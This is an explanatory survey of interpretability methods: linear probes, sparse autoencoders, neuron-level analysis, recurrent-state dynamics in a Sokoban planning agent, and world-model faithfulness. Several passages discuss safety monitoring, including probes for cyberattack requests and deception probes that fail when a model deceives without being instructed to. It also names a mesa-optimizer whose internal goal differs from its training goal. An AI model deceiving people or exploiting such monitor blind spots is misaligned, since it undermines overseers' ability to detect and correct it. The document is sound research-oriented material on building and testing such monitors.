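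These labels suit the task better, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains. A legal move traps the opponent's discs between two of your own, so the rule depends on which discs are yours and is the same for both players. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. Colour therefore combines two facts, whose disc it is and whose turn it is, much like "exactly one of the key and the door". A linear probe can't recover colour from a network that stores these two facts along separate directions.

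Garg has since shown that the original linear probes had found little. A predictor that is given who placed each disc, but ignores all later flips, distinguishes black, white and empty squares with 80% accuracy. Garg's linear probe for the same labels was only 74% accurate. When the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, the probe achieved 92% of the possible improvement over the baseline.

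Nanda and colleagues call the original mistake "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white are the natural categories for someone looking at a board. Even the corrected probes don't explain everything the network does. Late in the game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the full board, so it may have another method that doesn't need the whole board.

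### Information the network doesn't use

A network may also carry information that it never uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this by removing one property at a time from the activations of BERT, a language model. They fitted a linear probe for the property, removed the directions the probe relied on, and fitted another probe to what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's final step, which predicts words. Before any removal, its predictions were 94% accurate.

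| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removing the property | Word prediction after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The last column is needed because removing hundreds of directions does damage no matter what they represent. For detailed parts of speech, removing random directions accounts for nearly half the loss. A probe can find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, yet removing that property didn't hurt word prediction at all. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt word prediction.

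This result shows that a high probe score, by itself, is very weak evidence of what the network will do with the information. BERT may still use phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have finished using them, and their method removes only what a linear probe can find.

### When the setting changes

Probes often do worse on a new kind of data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mostly short inputs. The usual designs failed on long inputs. A common design scores every token (a word or word fragment) and takes the average. If a harmful passage of 100 tokens scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the average is 0.5 in a 200-token message but only 0.01 in a 10,000-token one. Using the highest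 scores instead of the average helped, even without any training on long inputs, so the activations evidently still contained the information that averaging had obscured.

Sometimes a probe learns something other than the intended concept. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five probes for deception. Each probe's score was the chance that it would rank a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. Three scored 1.000 on data like their training set. On one new dataset, most stayed above 0.95, but on another, the best scored 0.706. In the training data and the easier new set, the honest and deceptive examples contained identical answers and differed only in the instructions before them. In the harder set, the deception was in the answer itself. The probes had probably learned to recognise an instruction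 to deceive, which is of little use if a model deceives someone without being told to.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that the choice of instructions used to produce the training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well their deception probes worked. They recommend separate probes for particular kinds of deception.

A probe may also lose accuracy in a new setting because the network itself represents the concept less well there. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) took probes trained on ordinary chess positions and tested them on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces. The network was a transformer that plays at grandmaster level in ordinary chess but much worse in Chess960. Accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 12 percentage points,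 depending on the concept and the probe, and they conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. For knight outposts, one type of probe was about as accurate on Chess960 when trained on that variant (72.5%) as when trained on ordinary chess (72.4%). That fits their explanation, but they had only 40 Chess960 positions for each concept, which may have been too few to train the new probe well.

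A probe's score can fall because the data reveal less about a concept, rather than because the network represents it less well. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of imaginary scientific studies, then changed the data so that they revealed less about a hidden quantity. In the largest model, the main probe's r² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the best possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still achieved about four-fifths of the possible improvement over the floor.

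A probe can keep working when the test conditions change. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a fixed probe detected a language model's mistakes better than the model's own confidence did. It kept that advantage on all six models when the test changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference, and on five when the test made two changes at once.

### When to start with a probe

A poor score is usually harder to interpret than a good one. The network may lack the concept, store it non-linearly, or use a related concept that nobody has tested for. The interpreter may also have chosen the wrong layer or collected too few examples. Lomasov and colleagues found that accuracy on human chess concepts fell from around 80% in early layers to 50–65% in deep ones, which they describe as "alien". But threats faded similarly in AlphaZero, possibly because the network had finished using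 them. Before concluding that a concept is absent, it makes sense to try other layers, a non-linear probe with controls, and concepts that divide up the same facts differently.

Someone also has to think of a concept before a probe can test for it. Räz compares this to a problem in the philosophy of science, where the best explanation on a list may be false because the true one isn't on it. Similarly, an interpreter who tests a hundred human concepts and finds that one fits fairly well may have missed the concept the agent uses.

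Probing is still the right first step when the concept is clear and labels are easy to get, as in a game or simulator, where the program already stores the position of every object. The network computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds little computation, and the interpreter can quickly compare every layer and every stage of training. A successful probe with good controls also gives the interpreter a specific direction to alter next, to test whether the agent uses it.

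## Splitting activations into parts without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train only on activations, without the list of concepts a probe needs. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called a dictionary. People label the directions afterwards by looking at when each one is in use.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

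Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of a typical size on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on a lot of text and record the activation a at every token. Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million tokens, and each activation was a list of 2,304 numbers.
2. An encoder turns a into a much longer list, f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc), where σ typically replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature. Here there were 73,728 of them.
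3. A decoder rebuilds the activation as â = W_dec f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so â is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant.
4. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the loss ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The sparsity penalty charges for total strength, so most features stay at zero for any given token. All directions have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.
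5. For each feature, collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and describe what they have in common. Since there are so many features, a language model usually writes these labels, and researchers score a label by how well it predicts where the feature is active.

The penalty also reduces the strengths of features that should be active. Many newer SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features for each token, a design called TopK.

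An SAE could undo the rotation in the key-and-door agent without any information about keys or doors. If both facts are usually false, the sparsest way to rebuild the agent's four pairs of numbers from two features uses the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). An interpreter would then notice that the agent has the key whenever the first feature is active.

### Why an "animal" feature can miss dogs

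The sparsity penalty can also produce misleading features. Suppose a network represents "animal" by a direction a and "dog" by a direction d, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Every dog is an animal, so the activation for a dog is a + d. An SAE with separate features for the two needs a strength of 1 on each, and the penalty applies to their sum, 2. But the SAE could instead learn the merged direction (a + d)/√2, which also has length 1. It would then reconstruct the activation exactly with a single strength of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty would be lower.

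The merged feature reduces the loss by 0.59λ on every dog. It needs no extra room in the dictionary because "dog" never occurs without "animal". The SAE still has a feature in the direction a, which activates for cats and horses but not for dogs. TopK has the same problem because the merged feature takes one of the k places, while separate features would take two.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect and demonstrated it with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, it merged the two as described above.

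Chanin and colleagues also found a real case in Gemma-2-2B. One feature in a published SAE seems to mean "starts with S", but it stays off for the word "short", which the model can spell. A feature for "short" is active instead, and deleting it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the small part of that feature's direction that pointed towards "starts with S", deleting the feature no longer had a significant effect.

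"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't fix it. An interpreter could miss the problem because the label fits every example that activates the feature. A feature labelled "deception" could look convincing but stay off for a common kind of deception because a more specific feature activates instead.

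### Different runs find different features

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn many different features, although they should learn the same ones if SAEs find the features a network really uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. They paired the features of the two SAEs to get the best overall match, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The SAEs shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. SAEs trained with the summed penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs.

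Many of the unshared features were readable. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the most similar feature in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. A single SAE therefore misses features that a person could easily understand.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results. Across 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though with a smaller dictionary and a looser test for a match. Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or almost none. Deleting unstable features damaged the reconstruction less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features' directions also covered much the same region of activation space in every run. The SAEs apparently divided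 that region along different axes, which is the same rotation problem as in the key-and-door agent.

### The circle of weekdays

Some representations have no single correct choice of axes. Pierucci and colleagues cite work in which language models represented weekdays and months as circles and used these circles for calendar arithmetic. If Monday is at angle zero and each following day is a seventh of a turn further on, "four days after Friday" is a rotation by four-sevenths of a turn from Friday, which ends at Tuesday.

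A single direction can't capture this circle, because Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62 along the Monday direction. An SAE can give each day its own direction, and the seven features would be easy to label, but the labels wouldn't show that Sunday is next to Monday or that the model adds days by rotating around the circle. Three directions 120 degrees apart could also reconstruct all seven days, and so could the same three rotated by any angle, so SAEs trained with different random seeds may learn different features from the same circle. When several features are active on related inputs, it makes sense to plot the activations in the space those features span before labelling each one.

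### Readable features from random networks

A readable feature might also reflect the text more than anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model label the features. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the labels scored about as well as those for the trained network. Labels scored near chance only in a control where each token's input was newly sampled noise.

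Heap and colleagues suggest that text is sparse, since most words are absent most of the time, and that a random network may pass this sparsity on. In random networks, however, the features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks the later features covered a wider range. A late feature that responds to many wordings of an idea is therefore better evidence of learning than a feature for one particular word, which a random network can also produce.

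Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and TopK, the best, recovered 43%. Almost all of the recovered directions were common ones.

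They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while holding parts of them at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for the quality of their labels, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.73 for making targeted edits to what the model knows, compared with 0.72. One version let each direction move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. That still allows a learned component of 0.6 at right angles to the starting point, so this SAE could learn a fair amount. The result is stronger evidence against the scores than against SAEs, since it shows that an interpreter can't use such scores to tell whether the dictionary is right.

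### The remainder

Even the normal SAEs in that comparison explained only 85% of the variance. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the uninterpretable remainder among the main drawbacks of learned features. Researchers often add this remainder back during experiments, as Chanin and colleagues did, so that the model's output doesn't change. Part of the computation may then run through something that no feature describes. The artificial test suggests that SAEs are especially likely to miss rare features, which may be the important ones for oversight.

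SAEs have also done poorly on practical tasks. None of the Gemma SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested could detect first letters as well as a linear probe. *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated set of verses about interpretability research, cites the finding that SAEs do worse than simple baselines on the benchmark AxBench. Probes are trained on labelled examples, so we should expect them to do better on known concepts. Their lead doesn't measure how useful SAEs are for finding concepts that nobody has labelled.

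Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved substantially towards work with nearer-term uses in safety, partly because of a growing need to investigate real cases of misbehaviour.

### Features that match but have no effect

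A feature learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may have the right direction and still be useless for monitoring. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy network that stored 22 known features in eight dimensions. A well-trained SAE learned a direction close to each of the 22, but two of these learned features were never active when the corresponding known feature was present, so deleting them had no effect. In a badly trained SAE, this was true of 17 of the 22.

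Bal traces the failures in the good SAE to pairs of features that the network stores in opposite directions, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. The usual match score ignores sign, so one SAE direction counts as a match for both members of a pair. But the encoder produces only positive strengths, so it responds to only one of them. Someone watching that SAE feature would never see the other member, though they could still steer the network along the same line. In GPT-2 small, Bal found close matches for only 7 of 83 concepts, and one of those 7 had no effect.

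Most features in real models do have some effect. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted features that respond to a single token, and the model's score for that token fell in 178 of 208 combinations of layer and SAE. But in one family of SAEs, the token nearly always returned to within twice its original rank, which suggests that other features carried the same information.

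A feature's output weights, which determine what it adds to the network, help predict its effect. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compared features whose output promotes a coherent group of tokens with others of similar size that were active at the same place in the text. Removing a coherent feature changed the model's predictions by a median KL divergence (how far two sets of probabilities differ) of 0.02 to 0.38, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.005 for the others. An interpreter should therefore check what a feature does as well as what activates it.

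### The case for neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that a second network may be unnecessary because the neurons in the original transformer's MLP blocks are already readable. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a non-linear function, and adds a fixed direction, scaled by the result, back to the stream. The non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change the computation. This makes individual neurons significant in a way that coordinates of the residual stream need not be.

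Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes retraining InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements. In the last layer, almost none of the original's neurons were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of the new version's were. Neurons in smaller versions responded to broader categories, such as all kinds of car, rather than to mixtures of unrelated things.

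Some neurons in language models seem to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to neurons that start detecting new, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think these patterns were unrelated.

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

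These percentages depend on how one counts. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines, so an auditor finds one job or several related ones depending on whether weak activations count. The percentages also depend on whether similar idioms in two languages count as one job or two. Cammarata says that including weak activations mostly adds related jobs and has less effect on whether a neuron looks legible. In a few small samples, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations. The 90% figure is best read as a rough indication, as Cammarata presents it.

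In Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found a reason to concentrate on strong activations. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of many "expert" blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate them, but the comparison passages were random, and random passages are much easier to rule out than text on a related subject. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

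### Replies to Cammarata

Independent work by Arora and colleagues supports part of the case. They looked for the smallest set of parts that explains how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 MLP neurons explained this almost completely, no more than they needed with SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they measured the output of the whole MLP block instead of its individual neurons.

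In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Those inputs have little in common, and an automated description of what activates the neuron never mentions "John". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

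A more serious problem is the number of neurons left to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could take in an explanation with 286,000 parts. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% claim itself.

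Other researchers doubt that the essay changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update for the field. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that interpretability was supposed to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Averages over ordinary text are weak evidence about how a model behaves in such situations.

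By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This is compatible with Cammarata's view that newer architectures are cleaner, but interpreters should still check each network before relying on its neurons.

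### An agent that tests a hidden rule

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied an SAE to a small transformer that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent sees nine objects and has to put each one into one of four buckets. A hidden rule decides whether the game accepts a move, and each episode uses one of two rules:

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
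|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

Nobody tells the agent which rule applies. It often begins with a move that fits one rule and switches to the other if the game rejects that move. Since its weights are fixed during these games, it must work out the rule from the moves and feedback so far.

One SAE feature was active when the agent started an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1. That move succeeded about half the time, as expected of a guess made before any feedback. Another feature was active when the agent put squares in bucket 2, and those moves were consistently correct. An interpreter who had never seen the rules could notice that the first feature accompanies risky opening moves and the second accompanies safe moves, and could begin to work out the agent's strategy from that.

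Tan and colleagues also grouped the features that were at least 80% precise for a given concept. Every decision that used a given bucket activated at least one feature in that bucket's group. But when any feature in the group was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time on average, because the features' false positives added up. For shapes, at least one feature in the group was active on 79% of the relevant decisions, and 72% of the decisions that activated the group involved that shape.

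The SAE's loss contained an extra term that rewarded it for predicting the agent's choice of action, so some features unsurprisingly correspond to actions. An SAE trained only to rebuild the activations would be a better test of whether these features appear without that term. The extra term is still sensible when the main goal is to predict the agent, since it makes the SAE less likely to discard information that affects behaviour.

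### Choosing the parts

In a transformer's MLP blocks, it makes sense to try interpreting the neurons first, because they need no extra training and capture the activations with no reconstruction error. However, the evidence that neurons are interpretable comes mostly from image and language models and doesn't directly apply to an agent's recurrent state. Single coordinates of the recurrent state, like those of the residual stream, may mean nothing, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a reasonable way to look for more interpretable directions.

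A good way to check an SAE's features is to train several SAEs with different seeds and another on a copy of the network with random weights. Features that recur across seeds, don't appear in the random copy and change the network's output when deleted are the best candidates for further study, even if nobody can label them. When individual features don't recur but together cover the same region of activation space each time, the whole region is a better unit of study than any single direction in it.

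The right size of unit also depends on what the interpreter wants to predict. In the hidden-rule agent, features for "triangle" and "bucket 3" describe a single move well. But to predict what the agent will do after a rejection, an interpreter needs to know which rule the agent currently favours, and that involves all four shapes and the game so far.

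## Following internal states that change over time

An agent with memory carries a latent state from each step to the next, so a state's meaning depends partly on what follows it. Two states can be almost identical now and lead to different actions ten steps later. Others look quite different but soon converge, so the difference hardly matters to the agent. A probe or sparse autoencoder applied to a single activation can't by itself distinguish these cases, so an interpreter has to study the latent dynamics, the rule by which the state changes.

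### Finding what a network remembers

Suppose a network has two units. At each step, each unit's new value is 0.745 times its own old value plus 0.245 times the other's. The sum of the two values acts as a memory, although neither unit looks like one on its own. Each step multiplies the sum by 0.99 and the difference by 0.5. After ten steps, the sum still has about 90% of its value (0.99¹⁰), while the difference has about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰).

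The sum and the difference are the network's modes, directions along which the update only multiplies the state by a fixed factor, called an eigenvalue. A mode retains information if its eigenvalue is near 1, fades quickly if it is well below 1, and amplifies small differences if it is above 1. Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, which describe a rotation.

In a real network the update is non-linear, so these factors differ from one region of the state space to another. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed measuring them around fixed points, states that the update leaves unchanged, and slow points, which it leaves nearly unchanged. For a network that updates in steps, with h as the latent state, x as the input and F(h, x) as the next state, the procedure is as follows:

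1. Run the network on its normal task and save many of the states it passes through. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used 10,000 for a network that classifies reviews.
2. Hold the input x constant, often at zero.
3. Starting from each saved state, adjust h (and not the network's weights) to reduce ½‖F(h, x) − h‖², half the squared distance the state would move in one step. A result of zero means a fixed point and a small one means a slow point.
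4. At each such point, compute the Jacobian J, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each unit on every unit's next value. A small displacement d then becomes roughly Jd one step later.
5. Find the eigenvalues of J, and start the network just beside the point to see where it goes.

Running the network until its state stops changing would find only the points that attract nearby states, but some of the most informative points push states away.

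At a point attractor, every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, so the state returns after a small push. Point attractors therefore suit storing one of a few options, such as whether the agent has the key. A line attractor is a continuous row of fixed points, with an eigenvalue of about 1 along the row and smaller ones in all other directions. The state can rest anywhere along the row, so its position can store a quantity such as a distance. A typical saddle has one eigenvalue above 1 and the rest below. It draws states in from most directions and sends them out in one of two directions, which makes it a decision point.

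Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. Each bit had its own input, and a pulse of +1 or −1 on that input set the bit. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three bits, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To check that the network used the saddles, they gradually strengthened a pulse that should flip one bit. The network's state passed closer and closer to a saddle, then crossed over to the new memory.

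Slow points can store information, as fixed points do. Another network had to output the average of the last two pulses, so it needed to store two continuous quantities. It stored them on a flat sheet of slow points that contained only two true fixed points. The state drifted along the sheet, but too slowly to matter in a task that lasted about 30 seconds.

### How a Sokoban agent plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The DRC, a recurrent network that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019, plays Sokoban very well. It is model-free, with no built-in simulator or search procedure, yet it solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move. The version that interpretability researchers have studied has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of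 the board. The network updates these numbers in three rounds, called ticks, before each move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether this agent plans, meaning that it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates their consequences and acts on the result. They fitted linear probes to predict two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. They labelled the squares using what the agent went on to do in the rest of the game. Each probe used only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer and had 160 weights, but it predicted far better than probes given the visible board.

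Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs on the board as arrows, which formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the agent started with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plan came to match its later behaviour more closely over the 15 extra ticks.

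The researchers then edited the agent's plans in levels built with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move to the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The figures in brackets are for random directions of similar size.

| Route edited | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
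|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| A box's | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

Results from the random edits to the agent's route varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 points, perhaps because any strong disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. The box edits in layer 3 are therefore the most convincing.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained how a separately trained DRC builds its plans. Single coordinates of a recurrent state need not mean anything, but here most of them did. Each layer's 32 numbers per square form 32 channels, each of which is a map of the board. Of the 96 channels in total, 59 were "path channels" that represent future moves. One might be active on every square from which a box will later move right, for example. The plan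 develops roughly like this:

1. The network activates path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Small patterns of weights copy this activity to the neighbouring square, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue.
3. Walls produce negative activity. The same weights spread it back along the route and erase the last few squares, which lets an alternative emerge.
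4. Where two directions compete on one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.
5. Other channels read off the planned move at the agent's own position, and the agent makes it.

If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a separate long-term channel stores the second move until the first is over.

At every step, Taufeeque and colleagues erased whatever the path channels had carried over from the step before, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Editing the box channels made the agent take a different action, chosen by the researchers, 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than editing along a probe's direction (82.5%). For the agent's own movement, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time and editing along a probe's direction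 20.7%. The researchers think the probes also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

Their account also led to a successful prediction. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and its plans failed on much longer routes. Multiplying its plan-extending weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 level.

The agent prefers short routes because its plans spread only a few squares per tick, so the shorter route usually connects first and suppresses the other. The path channels don't represent a route's length, even though the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step. A snapshot would not have revealed this mechanism, which Taufeeque and colleagues used to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. They also present the agent as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Here, the internal goal differs harmlessly from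 the one used in training.

They found the same main mechanisms in four other training runs, but 21 channels in the network they studied still have no label. Sokoban is also an unusually favourable case, because the latent state is laid out like the board and people already know what a route is. If an agent planned over something nobody could draw, the interpreter would have no arrows to look at and would have to rely on the kind of evidence that erasing and editing provided.

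### Looking at an imagined future

An agent with a world model seems easier to follow, since people can view its predictions of the future. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes Dreamer, a well-known family of such agents whose world model learns to reconstruct observations from its latent state and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. The agent improves its policy largely on predicted sequences of latent states, which the decoder, the part that reconstructs observations, can turn into pictures. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) shows such pictures for a robot's world model. When the planned action is to flip a light switch, the lighting in the predicted scene changes too.

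Each of these sequences is only one possibility. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) points out that Dreamer learns a distribution of latent states but follows a single sample from it. To learn whether the agent expects a door to be locked, an interpreter would have to decode many samples and count how many show it locked.

Other world models never learn to produce images. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to predict its own next latent state, so it can ignore visual detail that doesn't help with that prediction. Researchers who want pictures have to train a decoder afterwards, without changing the world model. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) did this for a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. The imagined frames showed the block in the right place but blurred its rotation, and irrelevant objects almost disappeared.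 In a second task, an irrelevant block sometimes appeared in the wrong place, which the paper attributes to the decoder "hallucinating". The decoded pictures therefore combine what the latent state contains with what the decoder learned in training, and a viewer can't separate the two.

An image decoder can also leave out what the policy needs. Its training usually penalises errors pixel by pixel. A ball that covers 4 pixels of a 64 × 64 image makes up 0.1% of it, so a decoder can omit the ball with almost no increase in training error, even if every action depends on it. Other things the policy uses, such as an expected reward, have no visual appearance. It therefore makes sense to train separate decoders for the quantities that matter. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) did so for a navigation agent and recovered free space, depth and object layout from a single state imagined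 0.4 seconds ahead.

Even a perfect decoder wouldn't show that the agent relies on the future states it predicts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a world model faithful if (1) its latent state determines the true state of the environment and (2) its prediction of the next latent state matches the encoding of what actually happens next. To test the second condition, they gave a model the start of an episode and the recorded actions, let it predict without further observations, and compared its predictions with the latent states encoded from the real observations. They scored the match with r², where 100% is perfect.

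Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested the agents DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 and the JEPA model LeWM on three simple control tasks. One was to swing up a pole on a moving cart. TD-MPC2 scored 97.4% after ten steps when it received exact positions and velocities, but only 29.6% when it received images, though it could still solve the task from images. They then removed the parts that predict reward, value and actions, and planned with its latent dynamics alone. Performance on the pole task fell sharply, so the other parts had been compensating for poor dynamics. An interpreter who looked only at the agent's predicted futures would have misunderstood how it succeeds.

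Probing single states can't detect this problem, as a related experiment shows. The experiment used the true state as the latent state and added noise only to the simulated transitions. Probes still recovered the state perfectly at each moment, but the prediction score and the agent's reward both fell. In the trained models, positions were easy to decode but velocities were harder, especially from images. Giving TD-MPC2 the true velocities at the start raised its ten-step score from 29.6% to 80.8%.

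Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present these results as counterexamples to the idea that success implies an accurate model, and they don't claim that every world model is unfaithful. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) found more encouraging evidence in two world models for the video games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read object positions and scores from the models' internal states, and shifting those states along the probes' directions changed the models' predictions accordingly. But according to *RolloutFaith* (2026), existing evaluations don't alter an internal state once and then follow the effect through later predictions. Such a test would be more relevant to an agent that plans several steps ahead.

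### Comparing dynamics in different coordinates

If someone has worked out how one agent's state changes, it would help to know whether a second agent's state follows the same rule. Comparing their units one by one is useless because the units won't correspond. Comparing the shapes their states trace out can mislead, because agents with different rules can follow the same path, and a single rule can produce paths of different shapes.

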